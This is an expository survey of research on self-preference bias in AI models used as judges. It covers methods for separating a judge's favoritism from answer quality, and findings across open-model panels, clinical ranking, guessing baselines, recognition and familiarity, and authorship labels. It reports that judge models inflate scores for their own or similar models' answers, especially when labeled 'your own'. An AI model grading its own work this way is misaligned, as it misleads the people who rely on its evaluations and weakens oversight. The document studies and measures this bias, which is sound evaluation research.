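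To separate the two readings, researchers could match passages by the model and by others so that every token is equally surprising to the model, then compare the entropy that follows:

$$H_{t+1}=f(S_1,\ldots,S_t)+\gamma\,\text{own}$$

Here $f$ is the effect of all the surprise so far, and "own" is 1 for the model's text and 0 for other text. If $\gamma$ is zero, predictability explains the gap, but if it is negative, the model responds to something about its own text other than its predictability. Repeating the test with other writers in place of the model would show whether that response is specific to its own text or occurs for any familiar style.

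*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a simpler version of this design to grades, comparing a judge's own outputs with others of similar perplexity. The judges' own outputs were rarely among the less predictable ones, so the comparison was reliable only for the most predictable quarter. A test of entropy would need many passages by other writers that the model predicts as well as its own.

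Even a clearly negative $\gamma$ would not show that a model can tell its own text from a perfect imitation, because the total variation distance between their distributions would be zero.

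## Measuring a judge's preference for its own answers apart from their quality

A model that ranks its own answers first may be right. More verdicts from the same model won't settle this, but a second judge can help. Suppose model A gives its own answers 8.0 on average and model B's answers 7.5, while an unrelated model C gives the same answers 7.0 and 6.5. C's scores are lower but differ by the same half point, which suggests that A's answers are better. If C instead gives both sets 7.0, A favors its own answers by half a point more than C does.

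### Comparing candidates or comparing judges

When several models judge each other's answers, let $P(j,c)$ be the average result that judge $j$ gives candidate $c$. It splits into four parts:

$$P(j,c)=\mu+a_j+b_c+\gamma_{jc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_j$ is how generous judge $j$ is, and $b_c$ is how highly the judges as a group rate candidate $c$. The *interaction* $\gamma_{jc}$ is the part of judge $j$'s score for candidate $c$ that these three terms don't account for. The $a_j$ sum to zero, as do the $b_c$, and the interactions sum to zero for each judge and for each candidate. If judge $f$ favors itself, $\gamma_{ff}$ is positive.

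The obvious measure of self-preference compares the results that one judge gives to different candidates. With four models it comes to

$$P(f,f)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{c\neq f}P(f,c)=\frac{4}{3}\,(b_f+\gamma_{ff}).$$

The judge's generosity cancels, but the quality term $b_f$ stays, so a strong model looks biased even if $\gamma_{ff}$ is zero. (The factor is 4/3 because the other three candidates' terms average $-b_f/3$ and $-\gamma_{ff}/3$.)

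The alternative is to keep the candidate fixed and compare judges:

$$P(f,f)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f)=\frac{4}{3}\,(a_f+\gamma_{ff}).$$

Now the quality term cancels and generosity stays. In pairwise comparisons, every judge divides exactly one point between two answers, so generosity is zero and only the interaction is left. With scores, one has to remove generosity separately by looking at both candidates, as in the example with C.

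### Four families of open models

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) applied both measures to Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. On 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared every pair of candidate families in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No judge evaluated its own answers, so the results concern *family preference*, the favor a judge shows to related models. The table gives the share of points each family's answers received, and the two measures in percentage points.

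| Family | From its own family's judge (%) | From the other judges (%) | Comparing candidates | Comparing judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | −0.4 | 7.6 |

When a judge's ratings of its own family are compared with its ratings of other families, the measured bias correlates with the families' ability at $r=0.95$. Qwen therefore appears strongly biased and Yi neutral, although the two judges favored their own families equally. Yi's answers were the weakest of the four, which hid its judge's preference. When Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' ratings of the same family, every family received a lift of 3.4 to 8.4 points from its own judge, and the lifts no longer rose with ability.

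These lifts slightly overstate how far each judge departs from neutrality. When the Qwen judge favors Qwen over Gemma, Gemma gets less support from outside judges, which raises Gemma's lift. Without any family preference, judges would give their own families 50% on average. They gave 55.1%, so their own preference accounts for about 5 points of the average 6.7-point lift. The rest came from other judges favoring their own families.

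The measure also misses some preference because of position bias. In 55.4% of cases, the judge named a different winner when the answers were swapped, and Awuni and colleagues counted these pairs as ties. For the Gemma judge, the rate was 78.8%. Random errors alone can't explain a rate that high, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability $p$ each time reverses itself with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. Gemma must often have chosen by position, and choosing the first answer about 88% of the time would produce its rate. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift was 21.1 points, but this is not a corrected estimate because the subset gives more weight to stable judges such as Qwen.

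As an outside check on quality, two people labeled 400 pairs without knowing the sources and agreed on 266. Adding their verdicts to a regression barely changed the family effect. Removing the Qwen judge, however, lowered the average lift from 6.7 to 3.7 points, so the size of the effect depends on which judges are included. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, which may partly explain the effect.

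### Eight judges and 620 clinical questions

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer models on exact self-preference. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 clinical questions from practicing US physicians. Each of the eight then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, without names and in shuffled order. For the answer by model $j$ to question $q$, the *Answer Rank Bias* is

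$$D_{jq}=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k\neq j} r_{kqj}-r_{jqj},$$

where $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives the answer, with 1 the best. If the other seven judges place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it second, the bias is 3. This is the comparison of judges on a fixed candidate, and ranks remove generosity because every judge hands out each rank once.

On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked the same answers (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The average ranks in the table are calculated from the published win rates and overall rankings. The last column makes the same comparison using scores from 0 to 5.

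| Model | Average rank from other judges | Average rank from itself | Answer Rank Bias | Extra score from itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
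| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Measuring a judge's preference for its own answers requires accounting for how generously it scores overall. GPT-5.6 Terra scored every model's answers harshly, so it gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but it still ranked them more than two places higher than those judges did. Someone who compared only scores would conclude that Terra is biased against itself.

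The rank measure limits how much bias a model can show when other judges already rank its answers highly. They placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its bias could hardly exceed 1 however much it favored its own answers. Its result of 0.97 is close to that maximum and could reflect either a modest preference or an extreme one.

For 200 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking with each answer's source shown. The average bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15, a small but statistically clear drop. This is evidence against the idea that judges favor answers because they see their own name. Nearly all of the effect is already there under blind grading, so the judges must be responding to something in the text.

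Neither the grading criteria nor the format explains the preference. Judges still favored their own answers by an average of 1.26 positions on 100 questions graded without any criteria. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations between a model and a patient, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. Judges also ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did, but that average includes judges ranking their own answers, so it does not show that they prefer answers from sibling models.

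Answer Rank Bias compares judges on the same answer, but those judges can still differ in knowledge and standards. Suppose Sol has learned a new treatment guideline and the other models haven't. Sol will include it in its answer and correctly rank that answer highly. Or suppose Sol has learned something false about a drug. It will repeat the error in its answer and miss it when judging, while the other models rank the answer lower. Both cases produce a positive bias even though Sol doesn't favor the answer for being its own. Physicians could determine which judges were right, but Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with physicians. They also collected only one answer per model and question, and ran each ranking once.

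### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Tasks with checkable answers give a more reliable measure of quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used math problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that did better on a task also judged answers to it more accurately (correlations between 0.71 and 0.90) and chose their own answers more often.

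Much of this self-preference was legitimate. On pairs of math answers where exactly one was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

Both figures can hold because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 such pairs. If it picks its own answer in 95 of those and in 3 of the other 4, 97% of its votes for itself are correct, although it also picks its own answer in 75% of the cases where that answer is wrong. The 97% is weak evidence of fairness, since a judge that always voted for itself would still be right 96% of the time.

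The 86% may have an explanation other than favoritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer to it is correct. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time, and a wrong answer from any other source just as often.

To test this, they kept the judge and the better answer the same and replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an inferior answer from a different model. The judge's self-preference on a question is then

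$$p_{\text{own}}-p_{\text{replacement}},$$

where $p_{\text{own}}$ is the probability that it votes for its own inferior answer over the better one, and $p_{\text{replacement}}$ is the probability that it votes for the replacement over the same better answer.

Guessing can look like self-preference, and the smallest judge is the clearest example. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate a panel of three strong models gave them. Against answers from Llama-3.1-70B, this difference was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and only 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B, so small models appeared to be the most biased. But Roytburg and colleagues found that the 0.5B model was guessing, since it voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time. The larger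 Qwen models voted for their own inferior answers less often than the 0.5B model did, but more often than they voted for other models' inferior answers. After correcting for this, the larger models are the more biased ones. The table shows these and other results.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own inferior answer (%) | Votes for another model's inferior answer (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
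| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-ended instructions | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Open-ended instructions | 24.9 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-ended instructions | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math | 32.9 | 37.6 | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Multiple choice | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4 | One-sentence summaries | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues reran experiments from four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, this baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The earlier finding that judges favor themselves less when they reason before giving a verdict also no longer held consistently.

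The reduction varies widely between judges. It can exceed 100% if a judge votes for its own inferior answers less often than for others'. On math, the mean reduction of 98.8% includes 118% for Llama-3.3-70B and 63% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen2.5-72B keeps a self-preference of 20 points, though this estimate comes from only 20 problems. The remaining 10.4% is therefore an average over judges that keep none of their apparent bias and others that keep more than a third of it.

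The correction may go too far for GPT-4's summaries. The replacement answers came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer than GPT-4. Two summaries can lose to the same opponent even when one is clearly better, so GPT-4 may have voted for the replacements more often because they were better. This matters because Panickssery and colleagues based their claim of self-preference on such summaries.

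On tasks with a single correct answer, both the judge's answer and its replacement are wrong, but they may be wrong in different ways. The judge may then choose its own answer simply because it would rate that answer correct whoever wrote it. When Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were similar but less precise.

### Whether the two panels escape the objection

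The panel of open models and the medical panel both include good and bad answers, and they compare judges rather than counting a judge's mistakes. If every judge guessed, neither panel would show a preference. But if only one judge guesses, it can seem to favor itself when its own answers are weak. A Yi judge that guessed would give Yi's answers 50%, compared with 42.1% from the other judges. The real Yi judge gave them 49.7%, so Yi's lift alone doesn't rule out guessing. For a strong family such as Qwen, guessing would lower the lift.

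Even a strong model can seem to favor itself if it is uncertain mainly on the questions it gets wrong. Suppose model A doesn't know the answer to a question, writes a wrong one, and guesses when it judges. It gives its own answer 50%, while an outside judge that knows the subject gives it 10%, so A appears to favor itself by 40 points. Replacing A's answer with another model's wrong answer would show that A was guessing, because A would give that answer 50% as well.

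Neither panel included such a test. The human labels used by Awuni and colleagues don't substitute for one, because the regression adjusts for quality by the same amount for every judge. It therefore can't account for one judge missing errors that the others detect.

Guessing explains the two Qwen judges' medical results better than Sol's. A judge that ranks eight answers at random puts its own at 4.5 on average. The other judges placed the Qwen models' answers near the bottom, and the Qwen judges placed them somewhat closer to the middle, as they would if they often couldn't tell good answers from bad. Sol placed its own answers at 1.7, while the other judges placed them at 4.7. Uncertainty alone could explain that gap only if Sol were right about most of its answers while the seven other judges, including the more successful Claude Opus 5, were mostly guessing.

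More plausibly, Sol grades by standards that its own answers happen to meet. If those standards reward something other than quality, Sol's grades still show a source preference, even if Sol can't identify which model wrote each answer. Without physicians' verdicts, we can't rule out that Sol's standards are the better ones.

A different design avoids the problem of guessing by using only answers of about equal quality, so that a judge that guesses is as likely to pick the other answer as its own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models on a ten-point scale. They paired answers whose average scores differed by at most a quarter point, measured how often each model chose its own, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that didn't include that model's answers. More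 capable models were often no less biased. The two scorers' ratings correlated at only 0.66, so some pairs treated as equal in quality probably weren't.

### Judges with no preference or a negative one

Self-preference is not universal. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and score all the answers, and obtained scores for the same answers from three trained human raters. Leaving out constants that all judges share, their model of the score that judge $j$ gives an answer is

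$$\text{score}=\delta_j+\beta_j S+\gamma_j\,\text{own}+\lambda_j\,\text{family}.$$

Here $S$ is the average human score, $\delta_j$ is how generously the judge scores overall, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly its scores depend on quality. "Own" is 1 for the judge's own answers, and "family" is 1 for those of related models. Suppose $\delta_j=0$, $\beta_j=0.8$ and $\gamma_j=0.25$. If humans score two answers 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to the one it wrote and 0.40 to the one by an unrelated model.

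The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than this quality adjustment could explain. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. Human raters saw hardly any difference in faithfulness between models, but the Llama models gave low faithfulness scores, especially to their own answers.

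GPT and Claude judges also favored their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. This only partly agrees with the panel of open models, where the Llama judge's lift was the smallest but still positive. The two studies used different Llama versions and different measures of quality, either of which could explain the discrepancy.

The effects were small in absolute terms, but so were the differences between models. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0. The self-preference was about as large as the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it can decide which of the two scores higher.

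These estimates depend on judges and human raters sharing the same tastes in everything but authorship. If a judge writes formal prose and likes it more than the raters do, the regression will count that taste as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that adjusting for length barely changed the results, but they did not test other features of style. The human scores are also imperfect, so the estimates may still include some real differences in quality.

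The size and even the sign of the preference vary with the judge and the task, so developers can't correct A's scores with a figure measured on another model. If Llama 3 8B regularly marks down its own text, a student can learn that negative preference too.

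## Whether judges favor their own answers because they recognize them

The medical judges of Ansari and colleagues favored their own answers even when they saw no names, so something in the text must have influenced their rankings. Panickssery and colleagues propose that a judge prefers its own text because it recognizes it. This explanation rests on three claims:

1. Judges can tell their own text from other text.
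2. Making a judge better at this makes it favor its own text more.
3. No other factor explains both the recognition and the preference.

Evidence that judges recognize their own answers is mixed. GPT-4 recognized its own summaries fairly often, but the ten newer models that Bai and colleagues tested did no better than chance at picking a text's author from a list. Judges also favor their own answers less than early measurements suggested. After correcting for guessing, Roytburg and colleagues still found significant self-preference in seven of eleven judges on multiple-choice questions.

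### Training a judge to recognize its own summaries

To measure preference, Panickssery and colleagues reused the pairs of news summaries and the scoring from their pairwise recognition test, but asked the judge which summary it preferred. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 scored 0.71 on one-sentence summaries and 0.91 on highlights. GPT-3.5 scored 0.58 and 0.43, and Llama 2 was close to 0.5 on both. The researchers had no human ratings of quality, so a high score could partly reflect better summaries. As indirect evidence of bias, they note that when two models judged each other's summaries, their scores added to more than 1. If both had judged only by quality and agreed about it, the sum would have been 1.

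They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to answer the recognition question, using up to 500 examples. None of the training questions asked about preference. They also fine-tuned separate copies on control tasks, in which the model had to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the one that scored higher on a standard readability formula. The table shows GPT-3.5's results after training on highlights.

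| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Recognition, highlights | Preference, highlights | Recognition, one sentence | Preference, one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Its own summary, 10 examples | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Its own summary, 500 examples | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| The more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| The longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
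| The summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

After GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned to recognize its own highlights, its preference for them rose from 0.43 to 0.97. Its preference for its own one-sentence summaries also rose, although it had not been trained on any. The paper reports a linear correlation between recognition and preference across the fine-tuned versions of both models.

Better writing can't explain the correlation. When evaluators compared summaries by the fine-tuned models with summaries by the original ones, their average preference for the new summaries was only 0.46. (The researchers set aside some fine-tuned models that wrote nothing but the characters "1" and "2".)

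### Why the control tasks fall on the same line

The models trained on length, vowels and readability follow the same linear trend as those trained on recognition. Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence that training for recognition didn't create the correlation through some side effect. But the pattern has at least two explanations.

If recognition causes preference, anything that changes recognition should also change preference. Panickssery and colleagues argue that if a model recognizes its own text partly by length, then length training that changes both its recognition and preference scores wouldn't count against their hypothesis.

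Alternatively, fine-tuning may have taught the models a rule for choosing between "1" and "2" that they then applied to any similar question. A model that always picks the longer summary will pick it whether asked which one it wrote or which one it prefers. If its own summary is the longer one in 17% of pairs, both scores will be 0.17. Similarly, a model trained to recognize its own summary might keep picking it when asked which one it prefers.

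If this second explanation is right, the recognition and preference scores should be nearly equal as well as correlated. They are for GPT-3.5, where the two scores of the fine-tuned versions differ by only 0.03 on average, excluding the versions trained to always answer "1" or to answer at random.

Llama 2 fits this explanation less well. After being fine-tuned on a length task with one-sentence summaries, it scored 0.54 for recognition of its own highlights but 0.80 for preference. Training it to answer at random, which gives it no information about authorship, raised its preference for its own highlights from 0.51 to 0.75 and its recognition from 0.51 to 0.62. Fine-tuning can therefore raise a model's preference for its own text without training it to recognize that text.

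The two scores are also correlated across individual pairs of summaries, even before fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5 and one-sentence summaries, the correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.41. This means that if GPT-3.5 was more confident of having written its summary in one pair than in another, it also preferred that summary more strongly in about 70% of cases. But the same correlation would appear if preferring a summary caused the model to claim authorship, rather than the reverse.

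Davidson and colleagues' results support this reverse direction. The models they tested tended to claim the best answer, whoever had written it. When asked which answer it had written, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's in about 88% of cases, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's in only about 30%. Weaker models generally claimed the stronger models' answers. The overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred.

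Panickssery and colleagues don't claim to have proved that recognition causes preference. A stronger test would improve recognition without teaching a rule for choosing between two summaries, for instance by training only on single texts and then measuring preference in pairs. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports an intervention that needs no training. Shifting a self-preferring judge's activations along a direction derived from its biased and unbiased verdicts moved its choices towards an unbiased average, both with and without information about the source. Because the direction came from verdicts on quality rather than claims of authorship, the result shows that changing a judge's activations can change its preference, but not whether recognition causes that preference.

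### Swapping the labels on the same summaries

In another experiment, Panickssery and colleagues labeled each summary with its source in parentheses and then swapped the labels. The text stayed the same, so any change in preference must come from the labels.

| Summaries | Judge | Preference with correct labels | Preference with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
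| One sentence | GPT-3.5 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| One sentence | Llama 2 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Highlights | GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Highlights | GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Highlights | Llama 2 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

When comparing one-sentence summaries, GPT-4 preferred whichever one was labeled with its name. When comparing highlights, it strongly preferred the text it had written, even when that text was labeled with another model's name. The labels did not affect Llama 2's preferences in either case.

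GPT-4's result on one-sentence summaries supports part of the recognition hypothesis, because authorship labels clearly influenced its choice. The result doesn't show that GPT-4 recognizes its own summary without a label. Correct labels raised its score only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.73, which is consistent with GPT-4 already recognizing its summary, but also with it preferring that summary for its style.

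### Familiarity as a rival explanation

A judge might favor text that it finds predictable. Its own text tends to be predictable to it, so it would appear to favor its own answers even if it didn't recognize them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, tests this explanation on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people chose between two models' answers.

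The researchers first measured how differently each of eight judges treated its own answers and those of other models, using the human votes as the standard:

$$\text{bias}=P(\text{picks own}\mid\text{people prefer own})-P(\text{picks other}\mid\text{people prefer other}).$$

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The difference, a bias of 0.52, was the highest of the eight models, while three weak models had slightly negative values. The figure for GPT-4 probably overstates its favoritism. People preferred its answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, and some of the remaining 278 votes may have come from careless voters or people with unusual tastes. An unbiased judge would have disagreed with those votes too.

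To test whether judges favor familiar text, the researchers grouped pairs of answers by how much more predictable one was than the other to each judge, as measured by perplexity. Most judges chose the more predictable answer more often, and four favored it more strongly than human voters did. The researchers then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs written entirely by other models. If recognition mattered, a judge should have chosen its own answer more often than an equally predictable answer by another model. Four of the six judges showed no such difference. The other two, Dolly and StableLM, also showed little sign of favoring predictable text.

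These results make familiarity a plausible explanation for the bias of the judges in this analysis, which were fairly small open models from 2023. They don't explain the bias of GPT-4, the most biased judge, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexities. The researchers repeated the first step with newer Llama models, which also favored predictable text more than people did. But the collection had no human votes on those models' answers, and the researchers did not repeat the comparison between a judge's own answers and other answers.

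One of their examples suggests another cause. A user asked for a list of blue items, and GPT-3.5 gave one. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the objects around the user, then listed common blue things. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the direct list, while GPT-4 preferred its own answer. GPT-4 may have rewarded the caution that its developers trained it to show. If so, it would give the same credit to any other model that added such an explanation, even in wording to which GPT-4 assigned a low probability.

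### Why 61% is not a share of the cause

Awuni and colleagues also measured familiarity in their panel of four open model families. Judges gave the tokens in their own family's answers an average log-probability of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other families' answers. The difference is the natural logarithm of 2, so the judges gave tokens in their own family's text about twice the probability on average.

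The researchers then estimated the effect of family on a judge's support $p$ for an answer with a logistic regression. In simplified form it is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta\,\text{family}+\delta\,\text{likelihood}+\text{controls},$$

where "family" is 1 if the judge and the answer's author come from the same family, and "likelihood" is how much more predictable the answer is than its rival. Without the likelihood term, $\beta$ was 0.299. With it, $\beta$ fell to 0.116, a drop of 61%, but it remained statistically significant. For an answer that would otherwise get 50% support, these values mean that a judge from the same family would raise support to 57.4% before the adjustment and 52.9% after it.

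Awuni and colleagues say this does not show that 61% of family preference is due to familiarity, partly because coefficients in a logistic regression can change when a variable unrelated to family is added. Suppose half of all pairs are hard for a candidate to win and half are easy. Family preference raises its chance of winning from 10% to 25% in the hard pairs and from 75% to 90% in the easy ones. In each group the odds triple, so $\beta=\ln 3\approx 1.10$. If the regression doesn't include difficulty, it compares only the averages, 42.5% and 57.5%, and gives $\beta\approx 0.60$. Adding difficulty nearly doubles the coefficient, although the difficulty of a pair doesn't depend on family. The percentage change in a coefficient therefore doesn't measure how much of the effect the added variable causes. This mechanism would not explain the drop that Awuni and colleagues found, since it raises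 the coefficient in the example.

A more serious problem is that the same training could shape both a judge's predictions and its grades. If developers trained every model in a family to state the conclusion first, a judge from that family would assign such answers higher probability and also grade them higher. Predictability and grades would then be correlated even if predictability had no influence on the grades. A judge may also assign an answer high probability because the answer is correct, in which case predictability partly reflects quality.

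The remaining 39% is no better as an estimate of recognition. Awuni and colleagues computed likelihoods from only the first 400 characters of each answer, and such an imprecise measure of familiarity would leave part of the effect unexplained even if familiarity caused all of it. The judges in this panel also never graded their own answers, so they could at most have recognized the style of a related model. Awuni and colleagues note that a direct test would vary how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

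### Favor for answers by other models

Judges also favor the answers of certain other models, and recognition of their own text cannot directly explain this preference. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, fine-tuned small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used those three large models as judges. In most comparisons, the judge favored the small model trained on that judge's answers.

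Yet the judges could not reliably identify these related models' answers. Their accuracy was 41% to 53% when shown one answer and 30% to 52% when shown two, with chance at 50% in both cases. A small trained classifier correctly identified which of the three related models wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, so there were detectable differences between the models' answers. The judges might still have recognized something familiar without being able to report it, but their preference didn't depend on being able to identify the author.

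A judge can also favor models that believe the same things. To measure this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, defined a similarity score called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracies would do so. A high $\kappa_p$ means the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there are four options and each model gives the correct one an average probability of 80%. Independent models would agree on the correct option 64% of the time and on the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$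 is about 0.653. If the two models actually agree 80% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.42.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges decide, without access to the right answers, whether free-text answers by 39 models were correct. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy accounts for part of this, because capable judges resemble other capable models. With the models' accuracy held constant, the correlations for individual judges were still 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

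Shared mistakes are a simple explanation for why judges favor models similar to themselves. If a judge wrongly classifies a chemical reaction as releasing heat, it will approve that answer from any model that makes the same mistake, even if it doesn't recognize the author or the wording. Because the study is observational, the judge could also be giving higher grades to a style that similar models share. Either way, replacing a judge with another model doesn't guarantee neutral grades, because the new judge can favor models that resemble it.

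### Choosing story elements from a fixed list

In most of these experiments, a model's answers differ from other models' answers in wording, quality and content at once. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by giving ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same list of 200 sentences. Each sentence described an event, a character, a setting or a style for a story. Each model was asked 30 times to select the 20 sentences that would be most useful for a single story.

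Every model chose from the same sentences, so phrasing could not show which model had made a selection. A classifier could still identify the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, by comparing each selection with the five most similar ones.

The ten models then scored all 300 unlabeled selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. Seven scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly. Grok 4.3 and the smaller Qwen model scored their own selections 0.67 and 0.90 points lower than the rest.

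To separate preference from quality, Chae and colleagues fitted a model with terms for how generous each judge was, how good each model's selections were, and how good each single selection was:

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\beta_S\,\text{own}+\text{judge}+\text{selector}+\text{selection}.$$

With all ten judges, the self-preference $\beta_S$ was 0.18 points. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, it was 0.003, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. These two judges barely distinguished between selections, and at least 81% of their scores for each quality fell on two neighboring values. A judge that scores this way can seem to favor itself. For example, it might give every selection a 5.5 while other judges score its selections a point lower than other models' selections. The formula then predicts that the judge will also score its own selections a point lower, so its equal scores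 count as a one-point bonus for itself.

Since the result depends on excluding two judges, Chae and colleagues also analyzed all ten, letting self-preference vary by judge. The average self-preference was again not significant, but the judges differed considerably, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the quality scored. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about a third of judges would raise or lower the scores of their own selections by more than half a point. So the result is strong evidence against a shared tendency to favor one's own selections, but weaker evidence that no single judge does so.

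### What the labels changed

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that had received nearly the same blind scores from that judge. They showed the judge one selection at a time, labeled either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false.

| Who made the selection | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
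|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label "your own" raised the average score from about 4.5 to 4.9, whether or not it was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under this label than under the other label. Compared with their blind scores, six judges gave higher scores under "your own" and lower scores under the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores under "your own", GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the other label, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both.

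The real author made almost no difference, but the design largely guaranteed this. The experiment paired selections using each judge's own blind scores, so if a judge had already scored its own selections too generously, they would have been paired with better selections by other models. Only the first experiment tests whether judges favor their own selections when the author isn't labeled.

The label effect also appeared with ordinary text. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, which Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote in a uniform style. Labeling a proposal "your own" raised its overall score by 0.20 on a scale from 1 to 10, its novelty score by 0.24 and its excitement score by 0.21. The label lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so judges don't raise every score when they believe a proposal is their own.

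Chae and colleagues consider these findings evidence against familiarity, because each judge should have found its own pattern of choices familiar. This conclusion seems too strong. All judges read sentences that someone else had written, in random order, so their own selections may not have been much more predictable to them word for word. If judges favor predictable wording, the preference should disappear in this experiment, as it did. It should also disappear under the recognition hypothesis if the judges could not tell which selections were theirs, as Chae and colleagues also suggest. The blind result fits both explanations, but it shows that answers can carry a signature without causing a shared preference for one's own.

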